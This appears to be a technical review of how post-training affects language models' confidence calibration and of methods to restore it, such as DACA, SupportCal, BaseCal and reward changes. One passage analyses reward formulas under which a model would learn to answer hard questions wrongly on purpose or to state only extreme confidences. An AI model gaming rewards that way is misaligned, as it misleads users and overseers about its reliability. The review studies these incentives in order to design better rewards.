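Most tests of stated confidence score only the answer the model chose. Scoring all four options can produce a much larger calibration error. Suppose a chat model states 95% confidence in every option and chooses the right one 58% of the time, which is about the small Gemma's accuracy. The ECE is 0.37 if researchers score only the chosen answers, but 0.70 if they score every option, because only a quarter of the options are right. The higher figure is close to those in the table.

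With answer-token probabilities, by contrast, scoring every option lowers the ECE, because the probabilities of the four letters add up to 100%. When a model judges the options separately, its confidences don't have to add up to 100%.

This difference can account for much of the apparent conflict with Tian and colleagues. Inside the template, the six chat models had an average ECE of 0.608 for stated percentages and 0.220 for the token probabilities of answer letters, but the letter figures probably cover only the top answers. The chat models got 73% of the questions right on average, so even if they had stated 100% for every answer of their own, their average ECE would have been 0.27. Most of the 0.608 therefore comes from high confidence in options the models would not have chosen. On their own answers, stated confidence could have been better or worse calibrated than the letter probabilities.

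The scoring also affects the comparison with base models. If both versions stated 95% confidence in every answer they gave, the base models would be overconfident by 27 points on average and the chat models by 22, because the chat models are more accurate. So the base models' advantage in the table might shrink or reverse if only the answers a user would see were scored. The experiment is good evidence that post-training makes models more likely to endorse wrong options, but weaker evidence about how they rate their own answers.

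The timing of the confidence question may also explain part of the conflict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate message after the answer. When Tian and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and a single guess, ECE on SciQ rose from 0.234 to 0.340, worse than the 0.256 obtained by sampling.

Some studies measure models' stated confidence in their own answers before and after preference training, but the models they start from are already instruction-tuned. Leng and colleagues plotted two of these before-and-after pairs on CommonsenseQA, one trained with PPO and one with DPO. Stated confidences were spread over a wider range before preference training and concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards, as one would expect if reward models give confident statements higher scores. In OLMo 2, however, the calibration of stated confidence on TriviaQA improved after both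 DPO and reinforcement learning.

### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models reasoned about the question, then about their confidence, and then chose one of ten ranges from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The table shows results for three pairs on two sets of factual questions. NonambigQA is a version of Natural Questions without the ambiguous questions.

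| Non-reasoning → reasoning model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
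| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

The reasoning models had better calibration and discrimination in every row, even where they were less accurate. For GLM on NonambigQA, ECE fell by almost four points even though accuracy fell by seven. If both models were overconfident throughout, average confidence must have dropped by about 11 points. This is better evidence than a lower ECE that comes only from higher accuracy.

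Across six datasets, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is uncertain because the published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical on every dataset, which looks like a copying error.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning itself. When they stopped a reasoning model at successive points and asked for its confidence, its calibration gradually improved. Calibration got significantly worse when they removed steps such as considering alternatives and backtracking. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning.

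The improvement was much less useful on hard specialist questions. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test, the AUROC went from 0.522 to 0.537 for the Qwen pair and fell from 0.567 to 0.542 for the EXAONE pair. Every reasoning model had a Brier score above 0.25 there, which is worse than the score from stating 50% every time.

Reasoning models show a similar dependence on the domain. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five benchmarks. They describe the models as well calibrated when retrieving knowledge and poorly calibrated on questions that require expertise, such as graduate-level science. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when their answers were wrong.

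Greater reasoning effort made the models more confident in their wrong answers. This does not necessarily contradict the gradual improvement that Yoon and colleagues observed, because the experiments measure different things. A model may be better calibrated at the end of its reasoning than at the start and still become too confident when a user gives it a larger reasoning budget. The set of wrong answers also changes with the budget, because extra reasoning corrects some mistakes and leaves the more persistent ones.

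Mei and colleagues also gave models the finished reasoning and asked for a new confidence estimate, in some versions telling them to look for flaws. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it isn't safe to use the method on a new model without testing it first.

### SimpleQA and other difficult questions

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that many models get wrong. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered only 38.2% of them correctly and was overconfident. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, found that accuracy rose with stated confidence but that calibration still had a lot of room to improve. The larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions, whether confidence was measured by what they stated or by the agreement among 100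 samples.

The same pattern appears in other languages and subjects. In *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), calibration improved steadily with size across four Qwen2.5 models, but every model tested was overconfident when it stated more than 50%. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found that accuracy also rose with stated confidence on questions about software development, but all the models were overconfident. A user in these fields could therefore use the stated confidences to decide which answers to check first, but not as reliable probabilities that the answers are correct.

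The most recent evidence is less favorable. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used SimpleQA's confidence prompt on models from several families and found that the models consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. Confidence was almost always near zero when a model replied that it didn't know, so the number added little to the reply. A test that counts such replies as wrong answers could make stated confidence look informative even if it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones when a model tries to answer.

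Very hard tests, such as the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, also leave more room for overconfidence. A later model could have a lower ECE on this exam just because it answers more questions correctly. We could not verify any published calibration errors for the exam, and we found none for the frontier models of autumn 2026 on SimpleQA.

None of these tests of reasoning models and difficult questions includes a base model, so they cannot show whether post-training caused the overconfidence. Researchers could test the base versions of open models by using worked examples to teach the format. Lin and colleagues found that 50 examples in the prompt made GPT-3's stated confidence almost as well calibrated as fine-tuning did. If the examples came from an unrelated subject, the base and post-trained versions could answer the same specialist questions and state their confidence in their own answers.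 This would avoid scoring options that neither version would have chosen.

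## Can the lost calibration be restored on unfamiliar tasks?

Researchers can usually remove most of a chat model's overconfidence on multiple-choice questions if they have a base model and some questions from the new task, even without the answers. It is much less certain that a correction fitted on one task works on another. The few direct tests mostly use similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia or science questions.

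| Approach | What it needs | Tests on tasks not used to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a temperature to the base model's probabilities | Unlabelled questions from the new task | None in the main experiments |
| Have the base model score each answer | The base model, for every answer | Five question sets, with nothing to fit |
| Map the chat model's internal states back to the base model's | Both models' weights and unlabelled questions | Four sets of factual questions |
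| Fine-tune on questions with known answers | Labelled questions and access to the weights | One science test |
| Change the reward in reinforcement learning | Control over post-training | Six benchmarks |
| Train a predictor across tasks | Labelled questions from other tasks | Held-out tasks |

### Fitting a temperature without answers

Plain temperature scaling needs questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* replaces the answer key with the base model. Its method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), runs both models on the same questions and chooses the temperature that brings the chat model's option probabilities closest to the base model's:

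$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_{x\in A} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{chat},T}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

A is the set of questions on which both models choose the same option. DACA ignores the other questions because fitting to them makes the temperature too high. Suppose both models answer 100 two-option questions. On each question, the chat model assigns 95% probability to its answer, and the base model assigns 70% to its own. The base model is right on 70 questions. The models agree on 80 questions. On the other 20, the base model assigns only 30% to the chat model's answer. No temperature can lower the chat model's confidence in its answer below 50%, so fitting to these 20 questions alone would raise the temperature without limit.

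The table shows how the chat model's confidence changes and how far it then is from the model's accuracy. The last two columns assume different numbers of correct answers on the 20 disagreements.

| Questions used to fit | Temperature | Confidence | Gap if the chat model is right on 12 of the 20 | Gap if it is right on 6 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95% | 21 points over | 33 points over |
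| All 100 | 6.0 | 62% | 12 points under | None |
| The 80 agreements | 3.5 | 70% | 4 points under | 8 points over |

Dropping the disagreements therefore assumes that post-training made the chat model right more often where the two models differ. If post-training mostly introduced new mistakes there, dropping those questions removes the evidence of error that the fit needed.

On MMLU, the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, using its small validation set. These are the average ECEs:

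| Chat model | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi-1.5 (34B) | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The method that uses no answers beat the one that does in three of four cases, probably because the validation sets were small. A label only records which option was right, while the base model gives a probability for every option, which makes the fit steadier when there are few questions. With plenty of labelled questions, the advantage should disappear.

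DACA also worked when the reference model was not the chat model's own base. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so the researchers used three small open base models as references and tested on medical questions from MedMCQA. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama 3 (8B), 0.078 with Qwen2.5 (7B) and 0.070 with Gemma 3 (12B). The method can therefore be used on closed models if the developer reveals token probabilities.

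DACA also worked after different kinds of post-training. For three checkpoints built on Llama 3.1 (8B), it lowered ECE on MedMCQA to between 0.046 and 0.060, from 0.149 after instruction tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. The uncorrected figures show that DPO raised ECE considerably in this model, while RLVR barely changed it. DACA can also be used for open questions by applying it to P(True), which has two options. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the ECE of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model from 0.310 to 0.052.

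All of these temperatures came from questions of the same kind as the test questions. DACA therefore needs a batch of questions from a new task, but not their correct answers. A hospital that runs thousands of similar queries can easily collect such a batch. This is harder for a general assistant, where one user asks about tax law and the next about beekeeping, and nobody has sorted the questions into tasks.

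### Using the questions on which the models disagree

Disagreements are too common to ignore. In a later study, the median disagreement rate across models was 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA. Two methods from 2026 try to use the questions with disagreements, but both still produce a single temperature.

Dual-Align, by Luo and colleagues, looks at the models' intermediate layers. It converts the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the answer options, and finds the layer at which the two models' predictions start to diverge most sharply. From there on, it measures how evenly the chat model's support for its answer is spread over the remaining layers, expressed as an entropy. In the chat model that the paper plots, extreme confidence went together with unusually low entropy, a pattern absent from its base model. The method chooses a temperature that reduces this difference as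 well as the difference in final probabilities:

$$L(T) = (1-d)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{chat},T}\bigr) + d\,\bigl(H_{\text{chat},T}-H_{\text{base}}\bigr)^2$$

H is the entropy over layers, and d is the size of the jump at the layer where the models diverge. A question on which they part abruptly therefore has little influence through its final probabilities. The results on MMLU were much better than DACA's and close to those of a temperature fitted with labels:

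| Chat model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

The gains were smaller for other sizes of Qwen2.5. The 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.094 with Dual-Align and 0.103 with DACA, and the 32-billion-parameter model had 0.092 and 0.110. It is unclear how much locating the point of divergence for each question helps, because starting three quarters of the way through Llama's layers every time gave an ECE of 0.028, about the same as the full method in the table.

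The DACA column needs some caution because *BaseCal* reports 0.047 for DACA, not 0.078, on MMLU with what appears to be the same Llama chat model. Details such as the prompt or the choice of unlabelled questions evidently change the results by about as much as some of the claimed improvements.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, use a simpler idea. They keep every agreement at full weight and weight each disagreement by how seriously the base model took the chat model's answer:

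$$w = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(\text{chat model's answer})}{\max_k p_{\text{base}}(k)} \times c$$

The factor c is the average of the same ratio over one or more other base models of similar size. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If c is 0.5, each disagreement counts about a fifth as much as an agreement, and the fitted confidence is 68% instead of DACA's 70%. This change improves calibration if the chat model was right on 6 of the 20 disagreements, but worsens it if the model was right on 12.

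On real data, it usually helped. As the researchers put disagreements back at full weight, a few at a time, ECE fell until roughly half of them were included, then rose. Since disagreements tend to raise the temperature, this suggests that DACA left many of these chat models somewhat overconfident. Averaged over 12 models, ECE on MedMCQA was 0.051 with SupportCal, 0.067 with DACA and 0.319 without correction. Over seven models on MathQA, the figures were 0.057, 0.078 and 0.264. Some gains were large (from 0.198 to 0.113 for Yi-1.5 (9B) on MathQA), while others were too small to matter.

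The paper also works out when a best temperature exists at all. If z_k are the chat model's logits and z̄ is their average, the fit has a finite solution exactly when the weighted average over questions of

$$m = \sum_k p_{\text{base}}(k)\,z_k - \bar z$$

is positive. This corrects a claim in the DACA paper, that a disagreement calls for an infinite temperature whenever the base model gives the chat model's answer less than an even share. The claim holds for two options but not always for more. Suppose a chat model gives four options about 50%, 45%, 2.5% and 2.5%, and the base model gives them 20%, 70%, 5% and 5%. The best temperature is then about 1.4. Both models have ruled out the same two options, and a very high temperature would bring those options back. Some disagreements are therefore harmless, which is another reason not to discard them all.

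SupportCal's experiments used 30% of each dataset for fitting and the other 70% for testing, so they do not cover transfer either. They also tested CAPE, a method that needs no fitting and no base model. It asks the chat model the same question with the options in different orders and combines the predictions. On MedMCQA, CAPE was far worse than SupportCal, with an average ECE of 0.180. On MathQA, it averaged 0.075, slightly better than DACA, and beat SupportCal on three of the seven models, including Llama 3 (8B), where its ECE was 0.018 against SupportCal's 0.061. Someone with a single question from an unfamiliar subject could use CAPE, but could not tell in advance whether it would work.

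### Letting the base model score the answer

*BaseCal* does not use a temperature. Its simpler version, BaseCal-ReEval, feeds the chat model's finished answer into the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This version needs no fitting, so it can be used on a new task from the first question, and the answer can be free text. However, it requires running a second model of the same size each time.

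The table gives the ECE before and after re-scoring for three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 → 0.031 | 0.341 → 0.112 | 0.212 → 0.027 |
| MMLU | 0.107 → 0.038 | 0.257 → 0.039 | 0.247 → 0.047 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 → 0.187 | 0.449 → 0.198 | 0.364 → 0.159 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 → 0.246 | 0.556 → 0.316 | 0.440 → 0.230 |
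| SQuAD | 0.526 → 0.296 | 0.601 → 0.322 | 0.446 → 0.213 |

Re-scoring improved calibration in every case, and on MMLU it beat DACA for all three models. On the last three tests, however, the remaining error was too large for the confidences to serve as probabilities. In five of those nine cases, the Brier score was above 0.25, which is worse than giving every answer 50% confidence. Fitting a temperature with labels from the same dataset reduced ECE to 0.05–0.13 on these tests.

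A version that uses less compute, BaseCal-Proj, trains a linear map to estimate the base model's final internal state from the chat model's. The base model's output layer then converts the estimate into token probabilities, so most of the base model doesn't have to run. Training requires questions but no answers. ECE averaged 0.186 over all models and tests, compared with 0.164 for full re-scoring. Results improved with model size, and on TriviaQA the ECE for Qwen2.5 fell from 0.139 with the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.050 with the 72-billion-parameter one.

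The success of a linear map is further evidence that post-training does not erase the base model's information about uncertainty. A more complex map was slightly better on average but much less consistent. For Llama on TriviaQA, the more complex map had an ECE of 0.153, compared with 0.039 for the linear map.

*BaseCal* includes the most direct test of transfer among these four methods. The researchers trained the map and fitted a labelled temperature on one of the four free-text question sets, then applied each to the others. On average, moving to a different set left BaseCal-Proj's ECE unchanged but raised the temperature method's ECE by 0.089. The researchers attribute the difference to accuracy, which varies between sets.

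This stability is a real advantage, but the figures for Llama suggest that the transferred temperature was still better calibrated on average. The labelled temperature had an average ECE of 0.063 on the sets it was fitted to, so the increase of 0.089 on transfer takes it to about 0.15, while BaseCal-Proj stayed at about 0.20. All four sets consist of short factual questions, so the test provides little evidence about programming or legal reasoning.

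### When the base model is miscalibrated too

Copying a base model's confidence also copies its errors. If the chat model's average confidence ends up equal to the base model's, then

$$\text{overconfidence}_{\text{chat}} = \text{overconfidence}_{\text{base}} - (\text{accuracy}_{\text{chat}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{base}})$$

If the base model is perfectly calibrated, the chat model becomes underconfident by however much post-training raised its accuracy. This error is usually small, since the gain averaged only 3.7 percentage points in the six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU with the same prompt. With that average gain, the chat model will be about 11 points overconfident if the base model is 15 points overconfident, and about 19 points underconfident if the base model is 15 points underconfident.

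The GPT-4o experiment fits this. The three reference models had ECEs of 0.095, 0.070 and 0.044 on MedMCQA, and GPT-4o's final ECE was lower when the reference was better calibrated. But the final ECE only ranged from 0.070 to 0.080, so a moderately miscalibrated reference may do limited harm when it is used only to set one temperature.

The failure was larger on *BaseCal*'s three difficult tests, where the base models gave high probabilities to answers that were often wrong. The measure may be part of the cause, since easily guessed tokens raise an answer's average probability. The base model may also share the chat model's false beliefs, because both learned from the same pretraining data.

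Calibration was similarly hard to restore when models classified the sentiment of tweets. On a three-way test with six chat models, average ECE was 0.166 with DACA and 0.151 with SupportCal. Neither method came close to its results on medicine or mathematics, perhaps because the base models were miscalibrated or because a single temperature was too crude.

Base models are least reliable in some of the situations where a user would most want a reference. In earlier tests, they were underconfident when they reasoned step by step, tended to avoid "none of the above", and were worse calibrated on questions with up to ten options. Someone with a new task can't tell whether the base model is unreliable on it without marking some answers, and a few dozen would already be enough to fit a rough temperature. It is probably best to apply the base model's correction first and use any labelled questions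 to check it.

### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

A developer with labelled questions can change the model itself. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fine-tunes chat models to produce the letter of the correct answer on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. The researchers call this calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), although the version they report needs no explicit penalty for miscalibration.

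Their theory divides models into two regimes at a*, the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model with accuracy a below a* is in the calibratable regime, where training can in principle bring the calibration error to zero without lowering accuracy. A well-trained model there has a calibration error of at most 2(a* − a). Above a*, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error is unavoidable, and raising accuracy worsens calibration.

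The second regime is less absolute than its name suggests, since a model of any accuracy can reach a top-answer ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. No one can measure a* directly, either. The boundary is better understood as a warning about training that makes a model more accurate on the questions it is trained on but raises its confidence even more.

The researchers produce that situation with a second version, regularized CFT, which also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. Because this raises accuracy sharply, they add a penalty that pulls the confidences towards the accuracy observed in each confidence bin. Used alone, the penalty reduced a model to random guessing, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

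The researchers tested the models out of domain on ARC-Challenge, whose questions were not in the training data. They also applied a temperature fitted on the three training datasets to ARC-Challenge.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, temperature | ECE, CFT | ECE, regularized CFT | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, regularized CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (8B) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.081 | 78.1% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
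| Vicuna (7B) | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 52.3% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.078 | 66.4% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.073 | 75.7% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

CFT carried over well, reducing ECE for all four models without lowering accuracy. However, the transferred temperature did as well or better for two of them, needs much less compute, and doesn't change the model's other behaviour. The new test is also only a mild change, because it uses science questions with lettered answers and the training data already included science questions from OpenBookQA. A test with written answers or a distant subject would be much more informative.

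Regularized CFT raised Tülu's accuracy on held-out questions from the three training datasets from 62% to 83%, but raised its accuracy on ARC by less than two percentage points. Most of what Tülu learned was evidently specific to those datasets. Every model was also worse calibrated on ARC after regularized CFT than after plain CFT, so there is little reason to prefer regularized CFT for unfamiliar tasks.

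To check CFT for side effects, the researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the preferred of two responses. After CFT, the rate stayed almost the same or rose slightly (from 73.0% to 74.6% for Tülu). This check does not examine text the models write, so it could miss a decline in the quality of their conversation.

### Changing what the reward pays for

Preventing damage to calibration would be better than repairing it. Leng and colleagues found that reward models are biased towards high confidence scores regardless of the response's quality, and they propose two corrections for stated confidence.

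In PPO-M, they give the reward model extra training. It sees each response with a high and a low confidence score attached, and learns to prefer the high score on the better response of a pair and the low score on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence score from the reply, obtains the reward r̂ for what is left, and compares that with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. With stated confidence s between 0 and 1, the final reward is

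$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the average is 2. A reply worth 3 earns 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. A reply worth 1 earns 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%.

This formula rewards high confidence in above-average replies and low confidence in below-average ones, but it doesn't reward stating accurate probabilities. If a reply has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below, the expected reward rises steadily with s, so the best policy is to state 100%. The formula can teach a model to tell its good replies from its bad ones, but a model that maximized the reward would state only 0% or 100%. The comparison with r̄ also depends on the reward model's score for the reply, which may have little to do with whether the reply is correct.

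Both methods lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO in Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral 7B over six benchmarks that included mathematics, science and professional subjects, with similar or better accuracy. The training prompts came from a general collection and not from the benchmarks, so the lower ECE is some evidence of transfer. Leng and colleagues also report that the models kept their general conversational ability. The best result they highlight is a 6.4-point drop in ECE on GSM8K with PPO-M, while accuracy rose by 2.7 points. That drop is modest, since ordinary PPO left an ECE of 0.88 on GSM8K when the model answered without reasoning.

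A different formula does reward the right amount. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and pay

$$r = y - (s-y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence, s. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (s − p)². This is largest when s equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

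Some penalties that encourage honest confidence lack the second property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would get 0, so the model would learn to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) train models to reason about their uncertainty. Such training rewards calibration only on tasks with checkable answers, so calibration on law or history depends on how well the model generalizes. It can generalize poorly, as it did when Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on hard arithmetic and then tested it on easier problems. Training on tasks with a wide range of difficulty should reduce this problem, as it did for P(IK).

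### Learning from many tasks at once

Methods trained across tasks address unfamiliar ones most directly. Thermometer, the temperature predictor by Shen and colleagues, needs no base model, which is an advantage over DACA. But it can only interpolate from the tasks it was trained on, and a new task may not resemble them.

In *Calibration-Tuning*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the language model itself using labelled answers. According to *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, both this method and Thermometer use P(True) to turn an open question into a choice between two options. This gives tasks with very different answers a common format, so a correction learned on trivia can be applied to essays or programs, but its accuracy there is as uncertain as it was for probes and P(IK).

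A newer method, CaliDist (2026), adds distracting material to a question and observes whether the model changes its answer, a signal that might depend less on the subject. According to the SupportCal paper by Luo and colleagues, though, CaliDist still uses labelled questions from each task to convert that signal into a confidence. The signal may well transfer to unfamiliar tasks, but the conversion has to be fitted again for each one.

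Researchers could compare the methods in this section on equal terms by fitting each one on medical questions, for example, and applying it unchanged to law, programming and translated questions. They could include an uncorrected model and one that always states the same confidence as baselines. DACA, Dual-Align and SupportCal produce only a temperature, so the published code and a few days of computing would probably be enough.
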